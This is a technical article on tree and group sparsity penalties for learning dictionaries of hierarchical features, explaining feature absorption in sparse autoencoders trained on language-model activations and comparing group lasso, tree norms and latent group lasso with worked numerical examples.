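# Tree and group sparsity priors for dictionaries of hierarchical features

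## Sparse dictionaries, hierarchical features and uniqueness

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, called atoms, chosen so that each item in a data set is close to a weighted sum of a few atoms. Dictionary learning means finding the atoms from the data alone. Researchers first used it on photographs and sound recordings. More recently, they have used it on the internal activity of language models, hoping that each atom will match one property the model represents.

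Many properties form hierarchies. For example, every labrador is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Standard dictionary learning methods treat the atoms as an unordered list and often damage the more general features. A tree or group sparsity prior is a penalty or probability model that builds the parent–child relation into dictionary learning. The main question about such a prior is whether it leaves only one dictionary that fits the data, or selects one by convention from several that fit equally well.

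### Codes and sparsity

The model is x ≈ Dα, where x is a data point, D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, and α is the code, whose coefficients give the amount of each atom in x.

In the plane, a dictionary with atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) can represent the point x = (3, 4) as 5d₃, as 3d₁ + 4d₂, as 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ + 2.5d₃, and in infinitely many other ways, because it has more atoms than the plane has dimensions. Exact reconstruction therefore doesn't determine a unique code. Sparsity is an additional assumption that narrows the choice by favoring codes with few active atoms.

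The number of active atoms is the L0 of the code, which is 1, 2 and 3 for the three codes above. Minimizing L0 directly means searching over subsets of atoms, which quickly becomes infeasible, so a common substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It is 5, 7 and 6 for the same codes, so it also favors the single atom d₃. Because the L1 penalty depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their number, it also shrinks them. If a method minimizes the squared error plus λ times the L1 penalty, with λ = 1, the best coefficient on d₃ is 4.5 instead of 5. The atoms also need a fixed length; otherwise the method could make the penalty negligible by making the atoms very long and shrinking the coefficients to match.

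### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same job with a small neural network. Its input is an activation vector, the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of one). The encoder turns that vector into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

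The vector f is the code, and the columns of W_dec are the atoms. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes most entries of the code zero. A latent is one hidden unit together with its decoder column. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the common training objective as squared reconstruction error plus a weighted sparsity penalty. TopK designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

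A classical method solves a new optimization problem for every data point, whereas an SAE computes its code in one pass. This makes SAEs practical for hundreds of millions of activations, although a shared encoder can miss the best code for a particular input.

The case for using SAEs on language models assumes that a model represents a property as a direction in its activation space. It also assumes superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as representing more features than a network has dimensions. If both assumptions hold and few features are active at once, an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, and dictionary learning is a natural tool for finding them. But the training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee that the atoms match the model's features. Such a match is hard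 to check because nobody knows the true features of a language model, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

### Features that imply other features

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a hierarchy by activation. One feature is the child of another if the parent is active whenever the child is, regardless of the features' meanings or the geometry of their directions.

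The running example has "dog" as the parent and "labrador" and "poodle" as its children. Their directions p, c₁ and c₂ are orthogonal and have length 1. The direction c₁ stands for what sets labradors apart from other dogs, so the vector for a labrador is p + c₁, that for a poodle is p + c₂, and that for a dog of any other breed is p. Two dictionaries fit these vectors exactly:

| Data point | Vector | Code with atoms p, c₁, c₂ | Code with atoms p, p + c₁, p + c₂ |
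|---|---|---|---|
| Other dog | p | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Labrador | p + c₁ | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Poodle | p + c₂ | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

With the atoms p, c₁ and c₂, the first coefficient is 1 for every dog, so it can be used to detect dogs. With the atoms p, p + c₁ and p + c₂, the first atom still points exactly along "dog", but its coefficient is zero for labradors and poodles because the more specific atoms already contain p. This effect is called feature absorption. An ordinary sparsity penalty favors the absorbed dictionary because it represents a labrador or poodle with one atom instead of two.

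Feature splitting is a related effect of dictionary size. A small dictionary may have a single atom for dogs, which a larger one may replace with an atom for labradors and another for poodles. Chanin and colleagues found a mild case among latents for the first letter of a word, where one latent responded to lowercase "l" and another to capital "L". They did not consider this much of a problem, since a researcher can find both latents and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent looks right on every example that activates it, and all the errors are on examples that fail to activate it.

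*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in a newer, second sense, for a dictionary in which one shared direction for fruit replaces separate directions for apple, banana and pear. The older sense, in which a child feature takes over its parent's direction, is the relevant one for damage to general features.

### The first-letter study

Absorption became known through experiments that Chanin and colleagues published in September 2024. They needed a feature whose presence anyone could verify, so they chose the first letter of a token. They mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, then gave another word whose first letter the model had to supply.

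For each letter, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer directly from the activation vector. They then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out, but no SAE classified as well as the probes. First-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be seldom wrong when active but to miss many cases, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss fewer cases but be wrong more often.

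In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) of 0.81. It was inactive on the token "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

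To test whether the model relied on that contribution, the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model preferred the correct letter to the average incorrect one. Removing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed only the "starts with S" component from latent 1085 and repeated the test, which indicates that the word-specific latent carried the first-letter information for this token.

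The absorption rate turns the same reasoning into a count:

1. Find the latents that together represent the letter. A second latent, or a third, counts as part of a split if adding it to a classifier raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are inactive although the probe gives the right letter.
3. On each such token, estimate the effect of removing every active latent. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.
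4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Shi and colleagues read the results as showing mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, meaning that in the worst SAEs roughly a third of the tokens the probe classified correctly counted as absorbed. Rates rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in those as well, including in TopK SAEs.

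The level of these rates is less reliable than their direction. Chanin and colleagues consider them underestimates, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weakly active. They also report that moderate changes to the thresholds make little difference. But Shi and colleagues note that the study doesn't estimate false positives and that it measures latents against trained probes, which may not match the model's own features. The measure also fails from about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. First letters are also an unusual hierarchy, because "starts with S" has thousands of children, one for nearly every word that starts with S.

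Still, if wider and sparser SAEs absorb more, a larger dictionary will not fix absorption. Chanin and colleagues concluded that tuning size and sparsity would not be enough. Among possible remedies they named group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding, two older techniques that build structure into the penalty. Others changed the training instead, as with the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the input. *A is for Absorption* appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, and its first-letter measures are still in use. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same set-up and the same 0.03 threshold.

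### Three questions about uniqueness

Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. Listing the atoms in another order changes nothing of substance, and neither does doubling an atom's length while halving its coefficients. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, put this in one line. For any reordering matrix P and any diagonal matrix S without zeros on its diagonal,

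Dα = (D S⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P S α),

so no amount of data can separate the pair D, α from the pair on the right. They call a sparse coding unique if every other coding with the same limit on active atoms differs from it only by one such reordering and rescaling. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) uses the same standard under the name "essentially unique". A dictionary that meets it, under stated assumptions, is identifiable. The two dog dictionaries are different by this standard, since no reordering or rescaling turns c₁ into p + c₁.

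Discussions of uniqueness often conflate three questions: whether the code is unique given the dictionary, whether the dictionary is unique given the data, and whether the tree is unique. The later sections answer them in that order.

Uniqueness of the code depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the classical result that if the spark exceeds 2k, no data point has two different codes with k or fewer active atoms. If two such codes gave the same x, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and multiplying D by it would give zero. Then 2k or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts a spark above 2k. In the plane example the spark is 3, so a code with one atom is unique, but codes with two need not be.

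Both dog dictionaries pass this test because each consists of three independent directions and so gives exactly one code per data point. Under the absorbed dictionary, the "dog" atom is inactive in the code for a labrador. The code would be ambiguous only if p, c₁ and p + c₁ were all atoms of the same dictionary.

Absorption therefore depends on the second question, whether the data determine the dictionary. The answer changes with the number of atoms each data point may use. Hillar and Sommer prove that when there are three atoms and each data point may use only one, one data point per atom is enough to determine the dictionary, because any other dictionary must contain a multiple of each data point. The vectors p, p + c₁ and p + c₂ meet this condition, so they determine a unique dictionary, the absorbed one. If each data point may use two atoms, the dictionary is no longer unique, because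 both codings in the table are allowed.

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 randomly drawn codes for every possible set of k atoms are enough for uniqueness, with probability one, provided that the true dictionary itself gives unique codes. With 16,384 atoms and k = 2, that is about 400 million data points, though far fewer might be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves a related result for noisy data, where the error in the dictionary grows only in proportion to the noise.

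The theorem assumes examples of every possible support, but a hierarchy forbids some of them, no matter how large the dataset is. In the running example, the parent–child rule excludes c₁ + c₂, which would have the marks of a labrador and of a poodle without being a dog. A single such point would rule out the absorbed dictionary at k = 2. The plain dictionary codes it with two atoms, but the absorbed dictionary needs three, because c₁ + c₂ = (p + c₁) + (p + c₂) − 2p.

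Whether the tree is unique depends on the dictionary. With the atoms p, c₁ and c₂, the "dog" atom is active whenever either of the others is, so the tree follows from the activations. No two of the absorbed atoms are ever active together, so with them the same data give three unrelated atoms and no tree. Even with the right dictionary, more than one tree may be possible. If two features always occur together, each implies the other and either could be the parent. If "animal" is added above "dog", "labrador" implies both, so placing it under "dog" requires another rule, such as attaching each feature to the most specific one it implies.

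## Why a plain sparsity penalty drops or breaks the parent feature

A structured prior complicates dictionary learning, so the first practical step is to check whether an ordinary penalty is good enough. When some features imply others, we can tell which codes an ordinary penalty favors just by comparing its value on each.

### The cost of coding a labrador

With the atoms p and c₁, the labrador vector x = p + c₁ has two coefficients of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. The absorbed dictionary replaces c₁ with the unit-length atom (p + c₁)/√2, which represents x with a single coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both codes reconstruct x exactly, but the absorbed one has a penalty about 0.59 lower. Dogs of other breeds have a penalty of 1 in either dictionary, so they don't offset this reduction.

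No dictionary that reconstructs these data exactly has a lower L1 penalty than the absorbed one. If all atoms have length 1, the triangle inequality implies that the L1 penalty of an exact code for x is at least the length of x, and equals it only if every active atom points along x. The absorbed dictionary reaches this minimum for labradors, poodles and other dogs. Any dictionary that does so must contain the same three directions, so the L1 penalty uniquely selects the absorbed dictionary here.

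Training can get there gradually. Suppose the labrador atom takes on a fraction δ of the parent direction, so that it points along c₁ + δp. The "dog" coefficient for a labrador can then drop to 1 − δ while the reconstruction stays exact. The L1 penalty becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross.

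The parent–child rule matters because it excludes the one case the absorbed atoms can't represent, which is c₁ without p. That case would need a negative "dog" coefficient, which an SAE does not allow. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the rule's effect by training an SAE with four latents on sums of four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still in 5% of samples. The rarer feature's latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the common feature's latent became inactive whenever the rarer feature was present. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

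### A condition on every optimal dictionary

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, turns this comparison into a condition that every locally optimal dictionary must meet. The objective is the average over the data of

‖x − Dα − b‖² + 2λ‖α‖₁,

with atoms of length 1, coefficients that are never negative, and a constant offset b. The method may choose the best code for each data point, without the restrictions of an encoder.

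The condition for an atom d uses the data points on which d is inactive. Each of these points gives a vector of the other atoms' coefficients, with each coefficient divided by its average over the whole dataset. The condition requires the vector with entries 1 − cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between d and atom j, to lie in the convex hull of these vectors. This means it must equal a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

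The condition compares two effects on the penalty. Shifting a small amount of direction d into atom j lowers the penalty at a rate of 1 − cos θⱼ per unit of j's coefficient. But where j is active and d is not, the shift would make d's coefficient negative. Avoiding this while keeping the same reconstruction requires adding a constant to d's coefficient on every data point, which raises the penalty, and letting the offset b cancel the addition. The constant grows with the largest coefficient j has while d is inactive. If j is never active without d, no constant is needed and the shift always lowers the penalty.

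For the "dog" atom in the dictionary p, c₁, c₂, the check goes as follows:

1. All the angles are 90°, so the target is (1, 1).
2. Whenever p is inactive, the token is not about a dog, so c₁ and c₂ are inactive too. Every collected vector is (0, 0).
3. The convex hull of a single point is that point. It does not contain (1, 1), so the dictionary is not a local optimum.

Changing the angles does not help, since the target reaches (0, 0) only if all three atoms point in the same direction.

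The absorbed dictionary passes the test. Suppose 80% of tokens are not about dogs, 10% are about other dogs, 5% are about labradors and 5% are about poodles. The labrador atom has a cosine of 0.71 with p and 0.5 with the poodle atom, so its target is (0.29, 0.5). The vectors collected while it is inactive are (0, 0) for non-dogs, (10, 0) for other dogs and (0, 20) for poodles. Their average with weights 0.946, 0.029 and 0.025 equals the target. The other two atoms pass in the same way.

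More generally, Dorrell proves that mutually exclusive categories pass if their atoms are at most 90° apart and some data points belong to none of the categories. Such atoms fail if every data point belongs to one of the categories.

Absorption is therefore a form of feature splitting. Both turn the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, but after absorption the atom that still points along "dog" represents "none of the other breeds". If the dictionary is too small to have a labrador atom, a companion condition on the reconstruction error forces the "dog" atom to include part of c₁, which is a case of feature hedging.

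### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On 65,024 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training dataset, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. They form 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again without a violation. There were also no violations in tests on sets of up to 100 latents, but these tests covered only the 25 latents that had come closest to violating the condition in pairs.

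Violations appeared when Dorrell used the same SAE on data unlike its training data. There were 146 violating pairs with activations from layer 4, 22 with layer 6 and 3 with layer 10, but none with the adjacent layers 7 and 9. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations, but English Wikipedia did not.

These violations are not evidence of hierarchies in GPT-2. In the French and German text, the apparent parents were latents that respond to foreign words in English text, and the apparent children were latents for ordinary grammar. On OpenWebText, one of these children was active 2,129 times, and its apparent parent was inactive in 2,115 of those cases. The pair looked nested only because the foreign-word latent was active so widely in foreign text.

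The number of pairs also makes the clean result on OpenWebText look stronger than it is, because a pair can pass if the child is active without the parent on a single token. The result does fit the theoretical prediction that a flat dictionary will contain no strictly nested pairs, even if the data are full of hierarchies. Looking for nested latents therefore can't show whether a structured prior is necessary. Measuring absorption on a parent feature with known labels, as in the first-letter study, is a better check.

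### One atom per ray

Enlarging the dictionary does not let it keep the parent alongside its children. If two atoms with different directions are active on the same data point, adding an atom that points at that data point lowers the penalty, by the same triangle inequality as before. Dorrell shows that with no limit on size, an optimal dictionary needs one atom for each direction from the offset b that contains data, except that data points within a distance λ of b need none. In a small experiment, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four atoms were ever active, one for each arm.

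The dog example has three rays, so the absorbed dictionary has already reached this limit. Real activation vectors differ in many ways at once and few lie on a common ray, so their limit would be close to a lookup table with one atom per token. SAEs with tens of thousands of latents are far from that size, but each added atom lowers the penalty by moving the dictionary closer to such a table.

### Where training can stop early

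Training may also end in an absorbed dictionary that is not optimal. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study partial minima, where neither changing the decoder alone nor changing the encoder alone reduces the error, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. Their objective has no explicit sparsity penalty, and they approximate it by counting only data points with a single active feature.

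One theorem starts from a latent that responds to several breeds of dog. If some encoder can produce this pattern, another can produce an absorbed version, in which one breed, such as the border collie, has its own latent and the remaining breeds share the old one. By another theorem, a partial minimum with positive error exists for every achievable pattern in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to two or more features. Together, the theorems suggest that training often gets stuck in absorbed patterns.

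The theorem about partial minima is too general as stated, because its proof checks the encoder's gradient in only one direction. When two orthogonal features share a latent, the decoder and encoder conditions can both hold only if the features have equal weights in the loss, M₁ = M₂. These weights depend on how often and how strongly each feature occurs. The result still holds for breeds that share the "dog" direction. Because their vectors have positive inner products, a partial minimum exists for any weights, provided the vectors are linearly independent.

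Tang and colleagues explain absorption differently from Dorrell. In their analysis, the absorbed pattern has a higher error than the best solution, so better training could in principle escape it. In Dorrell's analysis, absorption lowers the objective, and better training makes it more likely. The labrador example fits Dorrell's analysis better, because p and c₁ are always active together in that example, and Tang and colleagues' approximation omits such data points.

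### When the parent replaces its children

A sparsity penalty can also damage a hierarchy in the opposite way, by keeping the parent and dropping the children. *HiPACE* calls this "absorption", which is not the term's usual meaning.

The model in *HiPACE* has a parent direction v and child directions v + αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ are orthogonal with length 1, and α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active at once, the data point is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ. The objective is the squared error plus λ for each active atom:

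| Atoms | Squared error | Active atoms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per child, v + αrᵢ | 0 | k | λk |
| Parent v only | α²k | 1 | α²k + λ |
| Parent v and every rᵢ | 0 | k + 1 | λ(k + 1) |

The parent alone is at least as cheap as the child atoms when α²k + λ ≤ λk, or

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five, and it approaches α² = 0.25 as k grows. For k = 1 there is no threshold, because the parent alone always incurs a larger penalty. The formula therefore applies only to families whose members occur together, which excludes labradors and poodles if each token is about one breed.

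The last row of the table is the dictionary a researcher would want, with a parent atom that is active for every member of the family. Its penalty is always λ higher than that of the dictionary whose child atoms already contain v, which is absorption in the usual sense. A structured penalty has to change this ranking, but several dictionaries may still be tied afterward.

The evidence for the threshold is strongest on artificial data. The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings, but this check only compared the losses of the two strategies and involved no training. Trained TopK SAEs switched strategy within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160m, a small open language model, the team had predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated threshold and their measure of absorption, but found +0.41. They then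 developed a different measure, which compares how well the SAE's atoms match parent and child directions, and fixed it before testing it on new word families. It gave correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. These results suggest that the atoms reflect family structure, but they don't test the formula itself, because the estimate uses family size in place of the number of children active at once.

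### From the optimum to a trained SAE

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. They also don't account for the encoder, and an SAE's encoder often can't compute the best code. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a large gap between the optimum and what training produces. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to 128 parent–child pairs. The exact optimum for two nested features is known to merge them, but none of the 200 SAEs trained with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty had a latent that merged two features. None recovered all the features either.

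The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with the wrong atoms. For a typical feature, the closest atom had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required to count as recovery, and the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In one setting, Plascencia tried doubling the length of training and, separately, using a more standard training procedure, but neither had much effect.

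The SAEs failed in the same way when the data had no parent–child pairs, so hierarchy was not the cause. Tang and colleagues also found that, with 1,000 independent features, a ReLU SAE recovered none of them at the same 0.95 threshold, while a TopK SAE recovered 85%. Plain ReLU SAEs can therefore fail before absorption becomes the main problem. The toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues, which had far more dimensions than features, did learn the absorbed dictionary that the loss comparison predicts.

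*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that the optimal SAE is unique and matches the true features as these become extremely sparse, provided that no two feature directions have a positive inner product and the SAE has as many latents as there are features. This guarantee does not cover hierarchies, because the proof assumes that the features are independent, so that almost every data point with any active feature has only one. In a hierarchy, a data point with an active child feature, such as "labrador", always has the parent feature active too.

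## Choosing a group or tree penalty

The L1 penalty can set any coefficient to zero independently of the others, so it allows every possible support. A group penalty sets whole groups of coefficients to zero together, and the choice of groups determines which supports can occur. For a given dictionary, the code minimizes

½‖x − Dα‖² + λΩ(α), with Ω(α) = Σ ω_g‖α_g‖.

The sum runs over the groups g, where α_g is the vector of coefficients of the atoms in g and ω_g is a positive weight. According to *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, a review by Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011), the norm inside a group is usually L2, the ordinary length of the vector, or L∞, the largest absolute value among its coefficients.

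### Groups that do not overlap

In the group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, every atom belongs to exactly one group and the norm is L2. Its effect is easiest to see when the atoms are orthogonal and have length 1. Let y be the best code without a penalty. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, give the penalized solution for each group:

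α_g = y_g · max(0, 1 − λω_g/‖y_g‖).

With λω_g = 1, the group penalty shrinks the pair (3, 4), which has length 5, to (2.4, 3.2), and sets (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, to (0, 0). It either removes a group or keeps all its atoms. If "dog", "labrador" and "poodle" formed one group, the labrador atom would therefore have a small nonzero coefficient on almost every noisy poodle vector.

The sparse group lasso adds an L1 term, which can remove single atoms from an active group. The software package *sparsegl* (2022) controls the balance with one mixing parameter τ:

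Ω(α) = (1 − τ) Σ √|g| ‖α_g‖₂ + τ‖α‖₁,

where |g| is the number of atoms in the group. Setting τ = 0 gives the group lasso and τ = 1 gives the L1 penalty. *C-HiLasso* (2010) applies this penalty to dictionaries in which each group is a small dictionary of its own, for example one per musical instrument. A recording then uses few instruments, and few atoms for each.

Neither penalty has a parent–child rule. Once a family is active, the sparse group lasso allows any subset of its atoms, including "labrador" without "dog", which is the pattern absorption produces.

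### From nested groups to a tree

To put one atom before another, the groups have to overlap. Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, build penalties in two steps: one norm measures each group, and a second norm combines the results. Adding up the group norms makes whole groups drop out, and any norm above L1 inside a group keeps its members together. For a parent coefficient α₁ and a child coefficient α₂, their penalty with L2 inside the groups is

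√(α₁² + α₂²) + |α₂|.

When both coefficients are zero, increasing the parent raises the penalty at a rate of 1 and increasing the child raises it at a rate of 2. Once the child is active, a small increase in the parent from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the derivative of the square root with respect to α₁ is zero at α₁ = 0. The parent then becomes active if it improves the reconstruction at all, but "active" only means that its coefficient is nonzero, and it may be tiny.

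The tree norm extends this construction to a whole hierarchy, with one group for each node, containing the node and all its descendants. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) used it to learn dictionaries in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* and illustrated it on a six-node tree. In the version below, the root, "animal", has the children "cat" and "dog". "Siamese" is under "cat", and "labrador" and "poodle" are under "dog". The numbers are for a labrador, with coefficients of 1 on "animal", "dog" and "labrador" and zero elsewhere.

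| Node | Atoms in its group | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | all six | 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | cat, siamese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Siamese | siamese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | dog, labrador, poodle | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | labrador | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poodle | poodle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4.15 | 3 | 3 |

The penalty sets some of these groups to zero. Each group is a complete subtree, so setting the "cat" group to zero also sets "siamese" to zero. Any union of groups likewise contains all descendants of its nodes, so the remaining atoms include all their own ancestors and form a rooted subtree, here "animal", "dog" and "labrador". Only 16 of the 64 subsets of six atoms meet this rule, counting the empty set.

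Zeros can also arise by chance, as with any penalty. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) show in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms* that if every set of k atoms is linearly independent and the data have a continuous distribution, any solution with fewer than k active atoms almost surely has no such zeros, so its zero set is a union of groups. They also give a procedure for finding the groups that produce a desired family of supports, which must contain the overlap of any two of its members. Because the support with every atom active is always possible, a sum of group norms cannot prevent "labrador" and "poodle" from being active together.

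The last column of the table shows the number of groups with at least one nonzero coefficient, which the tree norm approximates. When only "labrador" is active, the count is 3, because that atom belongs to three groups. Adding "dog" and "animal" leaves the count at 3. In general, the count is the size of the smallest rooted subtree that contains the support, so adding missing ancestors does not increase it.

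Like L0, this count is not convex, so it needs a convex substitute. *Structured sparsity-inducing norms through submodular functions* (Bach, 2010) derives the tightest convex lower bounds for a class of such counts. For the tree count, the bound is the tree norm with L∞ inside the groups. As *Structured Sparsity* (2015) states, this result requires every coefficient to be at most 1 in absolute value, because beyond that range the norm keeps growing with the coefficients while the count does not.

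### Overlapping and latent group lasso

As Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) warn in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, "overlapping groups" can refer to penalties that are not equivalent. The overlapping group lasso applies the sum Σ ω_g‖α_g‖₂ directly to the code, as the tree norm does. The latent group lasso, which Jacob, Obozinski and Vert proposed in 2009, first splits the code into one vector per group:

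Ω_latent(α) = min Σ ω_g‖v_g‖₂, subject to Σ v_g = α and v_g = 0 outside g.

The minimum is over all such splits. "Latent" refers to the auxiliary vectors v_g, not to the latents of an SAE. In the overlapping version, an atom is zero if any of its groups is zero, so the zero set is a union of groups. In the latent version, one nonzero v_g is enough to activate an atom, so the support is typically a union of groups.

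The two penalties can select different supports even with three atoms and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Suppose the atoms are orthogonal, the weights and λ are 1, and the best unpenalized code is (3, 0.5, 0.2). *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (Obozinski, Jacob and Vert, 2011) gives the closed form for the latent version, which the table shows for nonnegative coefficients.

| | Overlapping group lasso | Latent group lasso |
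|---|---|---|
| Penalty | √(α₁² + α₂²) + √(α₂² + α₃²) | √(α₂² + (α₁ + α₃)²) |
| Typical nonempty supports | {1}, {3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Selected code | (2, 0, 0) | (2.01, 0.34, 0) |

The overlapping version sets the weak group {2, 3} to zero, which removes atom 2 even though it also belongs to the strong group {1, 2}. The latent version selects {1, 2} as a unit, so it keeps atom 2.

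The tree norm and the latent group lasso can both enforce the same parent–child rule, but they use different groups and shrink the coefficients differently. *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (Yan and Bien, 2015) compares the two. The tree norm groups each feature with its descendants, while the latent group lasso groups it with its ancestors. In the latent group lasso, the group for "labrador" is therefore "animal", "dog" and "labrador", and any union of such groups is a rooted subtree.

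### L2 or L∞ inside the groups

For the chain "animal", "dog", "labrador", with orthogonal atoms, equal weights, λ = 1 and a best unpenalized code of (3, 3, 3), the L2 tree norm gives (2.24, 1.62, 1.08). The deepest atom shrinks the most because each L2 norm shrinks all the active members of its group, and "animal" belongs to one group, "dog" to two and "labrador" to three.

The L∞ tree norm gives (2, 2, 2) for the same data. The norm of a group depends only on its largest coefficient, so reducing the smaller ones does not lower that norm. If no atom has a larger coefficient than its parent, the largest coefficient in each group belongs to its top node. The L∞ tree norm with weights of 1 then equals the L1 penalty and has no bias against depth.

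The disadvantage of L∞ is that it tends to make coefficients equal. If the unpenalized coefficients are 1 for "dog" and 3 for "labrador", the L∞ version returns (1, 1), which removes the difference. The L2 version returns (0.55, 1.11). The L1 penalty returns (0, 2), dropping the parent "dog", which both tree norms keep.

The choice also affects how strongly the penalty discourages absorption, although the child atom can still absorb part of the parent's direction under either the L2 or the L∞ tree norm. For the labrador vector p + c₁, the L2 norm is 2.41 with the atoms p and c₁, and 2.83 when the absorbed atom (p + c₁)/√2 replaces c₁. The L1 penalty, by contrast, is lower with the absorbed atom. But the L2 norm reaches its minimum of 2.30 between these two dictionaries, with a child atom along c₁ + 0.31p. The L∞ norm has its minimum of 2 at the clean atom c₁. If the parent is stronger, so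 that the labrador vector is 2p + c₁, the L∞ norm falls from 3 with the clean atom to 2.5 with a child atom along c₁ + 0.75p.

### Weights for depth and group size

The L2 tree norm's extra shrinkage of deep atoms grows quickly with depth. Yan and Bien study a chain with equal weights whose active coefficients all have the same true size. They prove that, with high probability, the ratio of a deeper estimate to a shallower one, relative to the same ratio in the data, falls at least exponentially with the number of levels between them. In a noiseless 50-level example where the code declined steadily with depth, the L2 tree norm exaggerated the decline, while the latent version with ancestor groups preserved its shape. They note that the stronger shrinkage may help if the true code is sparse enough.

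One correction gives each coefficient its own weight within each group, which the norm of Jenatton, Audibert and Bach allows. Yan and Bien test a scheme on chains in which a group's top node has weight 1, its child ½, its grandchild ⅓, and so on. The results came close to those of the latent version, but this weighting increases the computation needed for each code.

Adjusting one weight per group cannot remove the imbalance when parents have atoms of their own. "Labrador" belongs to every group that contains "dog" and also to a group of its own, so its weights always add up to more than those of "dog". *Tree-guided group lasso for multi-response regression with structured sparsity* (Kim and Xing, 2009) achieves equal sums, but in a tree whose variables are all leaves. The inner nodes of that tree are clusters of genes, each with a height between 0 and 1 that is lower when the genes are more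 closely related. For instance, a cluster of height 0.4 just below the root has a weight of 0.6 for its own group and 0.4 for each leaf, so the weights on every leaf add up to 1.

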